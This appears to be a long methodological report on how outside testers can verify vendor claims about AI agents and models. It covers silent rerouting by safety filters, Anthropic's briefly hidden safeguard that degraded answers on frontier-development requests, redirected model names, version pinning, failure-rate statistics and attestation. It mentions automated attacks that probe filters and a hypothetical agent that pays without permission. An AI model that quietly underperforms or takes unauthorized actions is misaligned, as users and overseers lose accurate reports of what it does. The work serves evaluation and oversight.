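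A benchmark run that week could have mixed answers from two models under the name GPT-5.3-Codex. Only testers who saved the full logs could have separated them. In the Claude Code case, by contrast, the model's name stayed correct while the software around it changed.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by the end of April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request. Vaughan also reports that after repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account until the restriction ended or the user resolved the flags through OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* programme, which gives vetted users wider access. A tester who ran hacking tasks one day could then be rerouted to GPT-5.2 for an ordinary coding benchmark the next day.

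An account's history can still affect tests of later models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 users may see a message that extra safety checks can take more time, with an option to retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. Whether the message appears depends on the request and on recent activity in the account. A tester's script needs a fixed rule for this option, because accepting it on only some runs would again mix results from two models.

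### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. When its filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train another model on Claude's answers, the request went to Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. The system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, described another safeguard that users would not see. If a request was about developing frontier models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

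*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording. Anthropic's methods for the hidden safeguard included rewriting the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and adding a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement listed the visible filters but not the hidden safeguard.

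Anthropic said it imposed the limit because it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the least scrupulous developers to ignore them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and released sooner.

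This argument has some merit. Some automated attacks on filters change a prompt slightly, check whether the filter still blocks it, and repeat. If the only sign that the filter acted is a somewhat worse answer, the attacker learns much less from each attempt.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that honest users can't report a false positive they can't see, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier filters. Anthropic could also widen the limit without anyone outside noticing. Safety researchers often do work that resembles frontier development, and several told the essay's author they could not tell whether the limit would affect them.

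Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic did not use a visible filter for AI research, as it already did for its other areas of concern. He thought the hidden limit looked more like a way to protect a competitive lead than a safety measure. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others.

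The company reversed the decision within two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and began visibly sending these requests to Opus 4.8. The API began returning a reason when it refused them. The company warned that users might now see more false positives. One commenter on the essay reported that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper.

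A tester who ran a general coding benchmark on June 9 or 10 would probably have noticed nothing, but one who measured how well Fable 5 designs training systems might have recorded a low score without receiving any notice or seeing a change of model in the logs. A comparison with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, might have revealed the gap, but only a few vetted partners could use that model.

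On June 11, Anthropic also replaced the system card's description of the hidden limit. The card's change log lists the edit, and a later passage still mentions that the first version altered the model's capabilities while it ran. But the section on safeguards no longer contains the 0.03% estimate, so testers who rely on a vendor's document should save a dated copy.

### Why filters distort tests of dangerous abilities

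The rerouting in Codex and Fable 5 depends on what the user asks for. This biases tests of dangerous abilities more than others, because a task that measures whether an agent can break into a computer contains just the kind of request that the filter looks for. If the filter redirects a share s of attempts to a weaker model, then roughly

measured score = (1 − s) × main model's score + s × weaker model's score

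Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has figures for three benchmarks that trigger the filters to very different degrees. ExploitBench asks an agent to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and counts up to 16 steps of progress. Mythos 5 shows the model's results without the filters, and Opus 4.8 is the weaker model:

| Benchmark | Attempts that set off a filter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
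|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Not given | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ExploitBench | 99.3% | 10.75 steps | Not given | 5.56 steps |

In ordinary use, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch, according to the launch announcement quoted by Interconnects. But on ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. An outside tester with a normal account would therefore have measured something close to Opus 4.8, and could have concluded that Fable 5 was about half as good at these tasks as the underlying model. Anthropic avoided this error by running its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

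The formula is only approximate. On Terminal-Bench, it predicts a score of 86.9% for Fable 5, but the measured score was 84.3%. Opus 4.8 may do especially badly on the flagged tasks, or switching mid-task may have caused extra failures. Chance could also explain the gap. If results on these 89 tasks vary as much as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the 3.7-point difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

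The filtered score correctly describes what an ordinary customer can get from Fable 5, which is useful for judging how well the product's protections work. But it greatly understates what someone could do after getting past the filter or stealing the weights. A tester with only a customer's account can usually support only claims about what customers can get.

When a vendor adjusts a filter, the model's ability can also appear to change. Anthropic said it would make Fable 5's filters more precise after launch. If the share of redirected ExploitBench attempts fell from 99.3% to 50%, then under the formula, the score would rise from 5.6 to 8.2 steps with no change to the model. Someone who saw only the two scores might report a worrying increase in hacking skill.

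It is better to report the overall score, the share of redirected attempts, and separate scores for redirected and other attempts than to leave the redirected ones out. On ExploitBench, leaving them out would keep only three of 410 attempts, and those three would probably be the least typical. Testers should also run risky and ordinary tasks on separate accounts, because flags from the risky tasks could get the whole account rerouted and lower the scores on the ordinary tasks used for comparison.

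None of this works with a hidden limit, because the tester does not know which attempts it affected. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic would not have helped either, because fifty tasks about training systems could all have triggered the limit and still been a negligible share of all requests to Fable 5.

### How far to trust a vendor's explanation

Vendors have better evidence about causes than outsiders do. Anthropic could remove one line from Claude Code's prompt and measure the effect, or search its code for the change that made Claude Code forgetful during sessions. Laurenzo analyzed thousands of sessions but could not separate the effect of a new effort setting from that of a new way of thinking or a different kind of work.

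Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic reported about Claude Code. Anthropic published the exact wording of the length-limit instruction, the API option that deletes old reasoning, and the program version that fixed the bug. A tester could send the same tasks through the API with and without the instruction, or with and without the deletion. This would test whether the changes can do the damage Anthropic described, but not how many customers they harmed. Cherny dated the effort change to March 3, while the report gives March 4, so a tester who splits old results at that change should leave out both days.

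The report gives no figure for the effect of lower effort and does not say what share of sessions the caching bug affected. InfoQ notes that the report also does not discuss Reddit users' complaint that Claude Code often passes work to the smaller Haiku model, which they could see only in detailed logs. Another Reddit user claimed to have found the length instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. Someone would need to record the full prompt in a named version of the program to confirm this.

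These cases can't show how often vendors make harmful changes. Anthropic and OpenAI explained the changes after users had complained, so the cases leave out faults that nobody noticed. Anthropic had tested for weeks before release without detecting the 3% drop, and in a product with fewer users it could easily have gone unreported.

Vendors' motives for a change are harder to check than its causes. A week before its report, Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing power was why it had lowered the effort level, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Some users suspected that the company also deleted old reasoning to save money. The reason for a change doesn't matter when comparing test scores, but it matters for predicting the next change, since a company that is short of computing power may cut effort again when demand rises.

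A company's admission of carelessness is usually more believable than a general assurance. Willison (2025), in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes Anthropic's September 2025 statement that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Yet it had already knowingly accepted slightly weaker results from Claude Code in exchange for speed, and less than seven weeks after the April statement it released Fable 5 with a deliberate limit on some requests. The statements may be accurate if they cover only how Anthropic serves a model and exclude default settings and safeguards. A tester who wants to rely on such a promise should ask the vendor which layers of the product it covers.

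## What vendors publish about versions and changes

Before asking a vendor questions, a tester can read any version numbers, change logs, model names and shutdown dates the vendor publishes. This information largely determines how much of a configuration an outsider can record and request again later.

### What the AI Agent Index recorded

The AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, surveyed public documents on agent products. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to help find 95 candidates and kept 30. Each product had to work mostly on its own, plan over several steps, change things outside the chat window and handle varied tasks. It also needed either a large audience or a maker that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry safety groups or had signed certain safety commitments. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suited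 to general work. These criteria excluded GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool, but not Claude Code. The final list has 12 chat products with tools, 13 business platforms and five browser agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

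The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The share was higher for the eight fields on safety and testing, at 135 of 240 (56%). In those eight fields, it was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

The Index names three products with documented outside testing: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. That count may be slightly low, because it omits Claude Code, whose entry in the Index cites an outside company's benchmark of attacks on agents. The Index also credits four products (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. Elsewhere it counts only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Part of the difference may be that the evidence for Claude Code is a section in the system card of a model, Opus 4.5. On either count, at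 least 26 of the 30 products had no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

The Index records much less about versions. It gives the months of a product's first release and latest update, and the name of the model, with its exact version where the vendor gives one. It has no field for the product's own version number, its change log or any way to pin it. For Claude Code, the model is listed as "Any Claude model", with a default that depends on the subscription. A date that gives only the month is also too coarse for this product, since Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026) covers versions 2.1.214 to 2.1.219 and a new default Opus model in one working week. A buyer can use the Index to find out whether anyone has published a test of a product, but not whether the result still applies.

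A survey of public documents can also miss tests that a company keeps to itself. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found nothing and "None" only when they confirmed that nothing exists. HubSpot states that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the results. The researchers read documents only in English and Mandarin, and they ran no experiments, so they could not check whether products behaved as documented.

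### Versions of three agents compared

The table compares Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity agent as of December 5, 2026. The Antigravity agent is a general-purpose agent that runs code, manages files and browses the web on a computer Google hosts. Older evidence has its date in the cell, and "unknown" does not mean "no".

| Question | Claude Code | Codex | Antigravity agent |
|---|---|---|---|
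| Visible version number? | Yes | Yes, as revisions of its open-source code | Yes, as a month in its name |
| Dated change log? | Yes, with a weekly digest | Revision history of the open-source part | Yes, in the Gemini API release notes |
| Published system prompt? | One withdrawn instruction (April 2026); the rest unknown | Whatever the open-source code contains | Unknown |
| Can a tester pin the scaffold? | Yes, for the part on the tester's computer | Yes, for the open-source part | Yes, until Google shuts that version down |
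| Can a tester pin the model? | By full name, though filters can switch it | By name, though filters can switch it | By name, though Google can redirect it |
| Record of which model answered? | A notice when a filter switches models | Detailed logs, and a notice of rerouting (April 2026) | Unknown; ordinary Gemini API responses named the model in 2025 |
| Stated notice before withdrawal? | Unknown | Shutdown dates listed; minimum notice unknown | Two weeks for preview models |

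According to Anthropic, the standard installation of Claude Code checks for updates when it starts and while it runs, then applies them at the next start. If a test opens a new session for every task, the version can therefore change between tasks. To keep the version fixed, the tester can turn off these updates and install an exact version by number, a method Anthropic had documented by October 2025. The `minimumVersion` setting is not enough, because it blocks only older versions.

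Anthropic also offers a "stable" channel, which runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. This suits a company that wants few surprises, but a tester on this channel would miss some of the worst releases that users on the default channel received.

The tester needs the model's full name, such as `claude-opus-4-8`, as listed in Anthropic's *Claude Code model configuration*. An alias such as `fable` is not enough, because Anthropic updates its aliases over time.

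Codex is one of seven products in the Index whose scaffold is open source, so a tester can save a copy and compare it line by line with a later version. Running the saved scaffold through OpenAI's API would not recreate the product, because OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. The same page says that the model an alias selects also depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the customer.

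OpenAI may also suspend access to some models after suspicious cybersecurity requests, and the API then returns the error `cyber_policy`. The suspension can cover a whole organisation that doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. A tester should count runs that end in this error separately, since they reflect the account's access rather than the agent's skill.

The Antigravity agent has the clearest public record of a scaffold change. When Google replaced the May 2026 version in September, its release notes listed the old and new tools side by side. The old version edited a file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces a range of lines. The new version also has dedicated tools for finding files and searching text, which the old one did with shell commands. A tester whose score changed that week could use the notes to decide what to look for in the transcripts.

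But the agent's dated name does not fix its model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the agent's default model on November 12, and lists no new version of the agent that day. A tester who had not set a model would have been given a different one under the same agent name. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon 新功能*, a guide in Chinese, shows how to specify the model in the agent's settings.

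Browser agents vary just as much. Browser Use and ByteDance's Agent TARS have open-source scaffolds, which testers can save, but Perplexity's Comet does not. ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can confirm that OpenAI's agent sent them, but the Index does not mention any version in the signature.

### Model names that moved

A vendor can change which model a dated name refers to, even though the date suggests a fixed version. On April 4, 2025, Google released a preview called `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, named after the March 25 version it served. On May 6, Kilpatrick (2025) announced a newer version in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and added that the March name "now points to" it, so developers did not need to do anything. A tester who had pinned the March name and did not read Google's blog would have got a different model without asking for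 it.

In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who had requested the March model posted an API response whose `modelVersion` field listed the May model. The user had spent hours looking for a fault in their own code.

Other users of the forum reported that the March name still reached the original model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* describes how they fixed the random seed, set the temperature to 0 and compared the text, log probabilities and token counts. On Vertex AI, the March and May names gave clearly different results, while two names for the March model gave identical ones. The users did not post the data. Rounding can make even an unchanged model's results differ between runs, so the differences alone would prove little, but two different models would be unlikely to give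 identical results.

The redirection also affected comparisons. One user pointed to a public test of how well models remember long stories, where the March and May previews now got almost the same score. The March model scored much higher under an experimental name that still led to it. Anyone who compared the two previews by name would have concluded that the update had made no difference, but both scores probably came from the May model.

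Google has since redirected many more model names, including some undated ones that it classed as stable. It defines a stable name as one that points to a specific model and says such models "usually don't change". Its example in July 2026 was `gemini-3.5-flash`, but in October it began sending requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Name requested | Released | Now leads to | Redirected | Weeks after release |
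|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | April 4, 2025 | May 2025 preview, at first | May 6, 2025 | 5 |
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | November 18, 2025 | `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | March 9, 2026 | 16 |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | May 19, 2026 | `gemini-3.6-flash` | October 8, 2026 | 20 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | August 13, 2026 | `gemini-3.8-flash` | October 8, 2026 | 8 |
| `gemini-4-argon` | October 13, 2026 | `gemini-4-carbon` | Planned for December 15, 2026 | 9 |

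The table lists only names that moved to a different model, so it does not show how long a typical name lasts. But a test repeated after three months can reach a different model even when the tester copies the name exactly. Google's release notes first mention the two October redirections on the day they took effect, though customers may have heard by other means. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A user in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* objected that Google's documentation promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models.

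Redirection keeps customers' software running, which an error message would not, but it is worse for testers, who would at least learn from an error that the old model has gone. Google warns that Gemini 4 Carbon can use more tokens than Argon on complex tasks and take longer over each request. If a benchmark limits the time for each task, the score under the old name could fall even though the new model is more capable. Google charges the new model's rates after most of these redirections, so an unexpected change in the bill is another sign that the model has changed.

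### What retirement does to a repeat test

In March 2023, OpenAI withdrew its first Codex models with only a few days' notice. Those models, which share little more than a name with today's Codex agent, were the subject of the 2021 paper on pass@k, and many researchers had built experiments on them. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the models available to those it approved. Anyone without approval who doubted a published score could still regrade any answers the original researchers had saved, but could not collect new ones.

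An agent version can also be available for only a few months. Google released the first Antigravity agent on May 19, 2026, and announced on September 17 that it would shut it down on October 5. After the announcement, testers had 18 days to run the old and new versions side by side.

Access can also end for some people before others. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a user reports getting an error when requesting Gemini 2.5 Pro from a new project, although Google's documentation still listed the model as available. Under such a rule, the original tester can repeat the experiment but an independent tester with a new account cannot, even though an independent repeat is usually more convincing.

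On December 1, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it had announced on November 2. The newer model does not accept the old settings for sampling and amount of thinking, so even a tester with perfect notes from the summer could not reproduce the model or the settings. Existing customers could run the two models side by side and measure the difference only until the redirection, 29 days after the announcement.

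### Legal duties to report a changed model

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026, covers frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law firm ZwillGen says the report must include details such as the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

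None of this amounts to a change log. The law does not define "substantially modified" or require the developer to list what changed since the previous version. It also addresses much larger dangers than a coding agent's worsening memory. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law covers risks of single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

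A change to the scaffold alone probably falls outside the duty, because the law refers to versions of a model. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, for example, affected only the software around the model. The wording offers little support for the argument that a scaffold modifies a model in substance when it gives the model dangerous new tools. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model, as HubSpot does, has not trained a frontier model and has no report to publish. Redirecting a name to another model does not seem to require a report either, since the developer has already released both models.

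Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request and give a version of it to companies that build products on the model. An agent's maker may therefore learn of a model change that outside testers don't hear about.

The Act's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to covering scaffolds. For the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm, signatories send the AI Office a report on safety and security risks. They must update it if a change seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable, and the code's examples of such changes include giving a model additional tools or more computing power while it works. A new scaffold that lets an agent control a computer for hours could therefore require an update,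 but an instruction to write shorter replies almost certainly would not, even if it lowered a coding score by three points. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

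## What would let an outside score support or refute a vendor's claim

Published version numbers and change logs rarely describe a product's whole configuration, so a tester has to decide what else to record or request, depending on the vendor's claim. For example, a score that refutes a claim about failure rates may be useless for checking whether last week's update fixed anything.

### Five kinds of claim

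Suppose the vendor of a browser agent makes the five claims in this table:

| Claim | Indispensable for checking it | What a score shows without that |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 completed 62% of these tasks in March | A version identifier and a date for every run | Something sold under that name once scored 62% |
| The product completes 62% of these tasks now | Recent dates and repeated trials | How the product did on some earlier day, give or take luck |
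| It pays without permission in at most 1% of purchases | Many trials of one configuration | A high failure rate can refute the claim, but a few clean trials can't support it |
| It completes more tasks than a rival | Repeated trials of both products in the same period | The difference between the products mixed with the difference between the periods |
| Version 4.3 fixed the unauthorised payments | A change log that names the repaired version, and repeated trials | The fault did not appear in these runs |

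Version pinning matters most for the claim about March. Without access to version 4.2, a second tester can only regrade the saved outputs, which may reveal a grading error but not whether the agent scored well by chance.

Testing a claim about the current product requires recent runs, because customers may already have a newer version than the one pinned for testing. A change log helps show when the results of those runs no longer apply to the product.

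Claims about rates are much easier to refute than to support. If an agent paid without permission in at most 1% of purchases, as its vendor claimed, two or more such payments in the first ten trials would occur less than 0.5% of the time. Supporting the claim takes about 300 trials without a failure, by the rule of three. All of these trials must use the same version of the agent, so the tester has to pin the version or at least record its identifier for every run.

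A tester can find out which of two products is better this month by interleaving runs of the vendors' current versions. If someone else wants to check the result next month, the test needs to use pinned versions.

Checking a vendor's claim to have fixed a fault requires the most records. During a gradual rollout, the tester's account may still have version 4.2 after the vendor has announced version 4.3. A clean retest also proves little if the conditions that triggered the fault no longer exist, perhaps because a shop has redesigned the checkout page that confused the agent.

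OpenAI sorts claims by purpose into what a system can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how systems compare under the same conditions. If a vendor makes the first type of claim, for example that its agent can complete a certain kind of task, a low outside score refutes it only if the tester gave the agent as much time, as many tokens and as good a scaffold as the claim assumes. If the score still rises with the budget, OpenAI recommends describing it as a lower bound.

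### A claim of at most 1% failures

In a made-up example, the tester asks version 4.2 to prepare one purchase at each of 200 online shops and to stop before paying. The tester's card statement shows that it paid anyway at six of them. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the tester would expect two failures, and the chance of six or more would be

1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k), summed over k = 0 to 5, = 0.016

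The chance is even lower if the true rate is below 1%, so this is good evidence against the claim. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.1% to 6.4%.

The vendor could still object to the choice of shops. Palia and colleagues distinguish tests meant to find failures from tests meant to estimate how often they happen. If the tester chose shops with confusing checkout pages, the six payments prove that the fault exists but do not contradict a claim about ordinary shopping. Drawing the shops at random from a list that covers ordinary shopping would avoid most of this objection. The tester should also check whether the six shops use the same checkout software, because six failures with the same software amount to roughly one finding.

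The vendor then announces that version 4.3 fixes the fault. The tester repeats the 200 purchases and finds one unauthorised payment:

| Version | Paid without permission | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 6 | 194 |
| 4.3 | 1 | 199 |

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven if the version made no difference. Of the C(400, 7) ways to spread seven failures over 400 trials, about 6.1% put six or seven in the first 200 trials and another 6.1% put six or seven in the second 200. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.12, which is weak evidence of a change.

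A fall from 3% to 0.5% is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because both percentages come from a handful of failures. If the true failure rate had been 1.75% both times, there would have been about a one-in-seven chance of six or more failures in the first test, and about the same chance of one or none in the second. The tester also retested because the first result was bad. Bad results are partly bad luck, so even an unchanged product tends to do better on a retest.

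One failure in 200 does not show that version 4.3 meets the 1% limit either. A product with a true failure rate of 1% would have one failure or none in 200 about 40% of the time. With 95% confidence, the tester can say only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%.

A test that allows one failure needs about 475 trials to support the claim. The tester should set that number in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a false approval more likely. A product with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass such a test only about 31% of the time, so a vendor whose product comfortably meets its claim has a reason to want a larger test.

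If the vendor has kept version 4.2 available, the tester can run both versions in random order during the same week, so that changes at the shops can't explain a difference between them. Suppose version 4.2 makes 15 unauthorised payments in 500 purchases and version 4.3 makes two in 500. If the versions were equally reliable, 17 failures would split this unevenly only about 0.2% of the time, so version 4.3 is clearly better. But two failures in 500 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.3%, so the test doesn't confirm the 1% claim.

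The same comparison could instead give three failures for version 4.2 and two for version 4.3. In that case, something other than the new version probably caused the improvement since the first test. The shops may have changed their pages, or the vendor may have added a filter on its servers that protects both versions. A filter would make the product safer even though the two versions perform alike. A change log that includes filters would help the tester decide between these explanations.

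Keeping the old version also allows a smaller test. The tester can return to the six shops where version 4.2 failed and try each one five times with both versions. If version 4.2 pays without permission in 12 of 30 attempts and version 4.3 in none, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Without version 4.2 for comparison, the tester couldn't tell whether the vendor had fixed the fault or the shops had stopped triggering it. The result would still cover only those six shops, and a variation on the original problem might still trigger the fault, as with Perplexity's repair of Comet.

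### What existing standards ask for

Published guidance calls for many of the records needed to resolve this dispute, but much of it is voluntary and some is still in draft.

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance recommends that a report state the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the methods used to get the best performance, and the checks for cheating and other distortions. It defines the tested system as the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards, but leaves out the date, region and account type, which can all change the result of a product test. OpenAI asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run in Codex, so that they don't rely only on a stripped-down interface. It does not promise to keep a tested version available.

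METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) shows why testers need to log changes to their own methods. It introduced new testing software and a larger set of tasks, with 73 added, 15 removed and 53 updated, for a total of 228. The estimated length of task that GPT-5 can complete rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. Since 2023, the length of task that leading models can complete had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones.

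METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs to separate the effect of the program from that of the tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old program. METR concluded that the switch in programs accounted for a fairly small part of the changes, and that most came from the new tasks and chance.

Such a comparison requires access to the old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It had run two others on the new tasks, with the old software, before they were withdrawn.

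A score can change without a new run. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported that correcting a mistake in the statistical analysis had lowered recent models' time horizon estimates by up to 20%. A tester who saves only the final score can't make this kind of correction later.

Government standards are less settled. On January 30, 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers both language models and agents. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and use five per task in their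 own research. They also want reports to state that a single run does not establish reliable performance.

NIST has since published two more drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, including tests of agents. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced on November 24, is open for comments until February 22.

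The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, completed a common guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. The guide tells testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, to keep full logs, and to state whether safeguards were on. UK AISI, the British member, reports that the Network agreed tests should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. The guide does not cover agent tests, though it says many of its practices apply to them.

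To detect a badly served model, the guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This advice needs care when the vendor's published score is the claim being tested, because a gap may mean the claim is wrong. The tester should check the set-up for errors, but not keep adjusting it until the scores agree.

Testers have also begun to set standards for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. Its first version dates from December 2025, and it is listed in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), says that disclosure should let other evaluators replicate a test where feasible.

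Palia and colleagues propose the record that comes closest to what a product dispute needs. Its 13 categories include build identifiers, the judge's version, missing runs and the events that should trigger a retest. Reviewers then classify the evidence as supporting the claim, partly supporting it, not supporting it, contradicting it or indeterminate. In the worked example, the first test contradicts the claim about version 4.2, and the retest leaves the claim about version 4.3 indeterminate.

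### Signed identifiers, hardware attestation and retained snapshots

Even a tester who keeps careful notes on a closed product usually has to trust the vendor's account of what ran on its servers. Some techniques would reduce the need for that trust.

A signed version identifier starts with a manifest, a file that lists the exact build of the model, scaffold, system prompt, settings and filters. A calculation called a cryptographic hash turns the manifest into a short string of characters, and in practice any change to the manifest produces a different string. The vendor attaches this string to each response, along with the time and a random number that the tester sent. It then signs all of this with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

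If the March and June runs carry different identifiers, the tester has proof that the vendor recorded a change, even without seeing the manifest. The random number prevents the vendor from reusing an old signature. A separate hash for each layer would show whether the model, the scaffold or a filter had changed.

The signature proves who made the statement but doesn't prove that it is true. A vendor could attach the old identifier to answers from a new model, by mistake or on purpose. Signing a response is easy, but keeping the manifest complete takes work, especially if separate teams change the filters and prompts every few days.

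Hardware attestation replaces some of the trust in the vendor with trust in a chip maker. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the server's owner can't normally read or alter. As the program loads, the processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The program can also hash the model weights and include the result. The tester checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from March. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

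Attestation can show that a particular program and model were loaded on a genuine chip. The tester's connection has to end inside the protected program. Otherwise, the vendor could present a certificate from one machine and answer from another. For an agent product, attestation would have to cover the scaffold and filters as well as the model. Matching hashes show that the software is the same, but someone still has to inspect the code to find out what it does. People with physical access to a server may be able to steal its keys, as researchers have done with some chips. To offer attestation, the vendor needs suitable hardware, has to rebuild parts of its service and loses some speed.

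A retained snapshot is a complete old configuration that the vendor keeps in working order for a stated period. With it, a tester can run versions 4.2 and 4.3 side by side. The tester can also compare the snapshot's signed identifier with the one saved from the original runs, since the snapshot alone does not prove that it is what customers had in March.

Storing a model costs much less than keeping it online. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices. If running it takes 16 chips at $3 an hour each, keeping it online all year would cost about $420,000, while opening it to testers for one week every quarter would cost about $32,000. Engineers would also have to keep the old scaffold and filters working. The vendor can't preserve other companies' websites, so a browser test would need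 saved copies of those sites or a reference agent.

For most disputes, signed identifiers and retained snapshots would probably be more useful than attestation. When Codex switched users to GPT-5.2 and Google redirected its March model name, the substitute's correct name was in the logs, but users weren't notified and lost access to the old model. Attestation is more useful when a tester suspects deliberate substitution, as with a cheap relay.

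### Objections to pinning

Keeping an old version available can expose customers to a known fault. Customers should not use version 4.2 to shop if it pays without permission, and an old model with weak filters could help attackers. The vendor can withdraw such a version from customers but leave it open to approved testers, who use test accounts and no real money. OpenAI set a partial precedent when it kept its first Codex models available to approved researchers. If even that is too risky, the vendor could run the tests itself under observation, though the result would be less independent.

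A tester needs the pinned version to check past claims and to measure the effect of an update. Customers don't use that version, which is a good reason not to advertise its score as the current product's score. A tester with a limited budget can run the main test on a pinned version and a smaller one on the live product, then repeat the live test when canary prompts or the change log suggest a change.

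A vendor may also tune the version it submits for testing. In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released to developers. When LMArena tested the released model, it ranked around 32nd.

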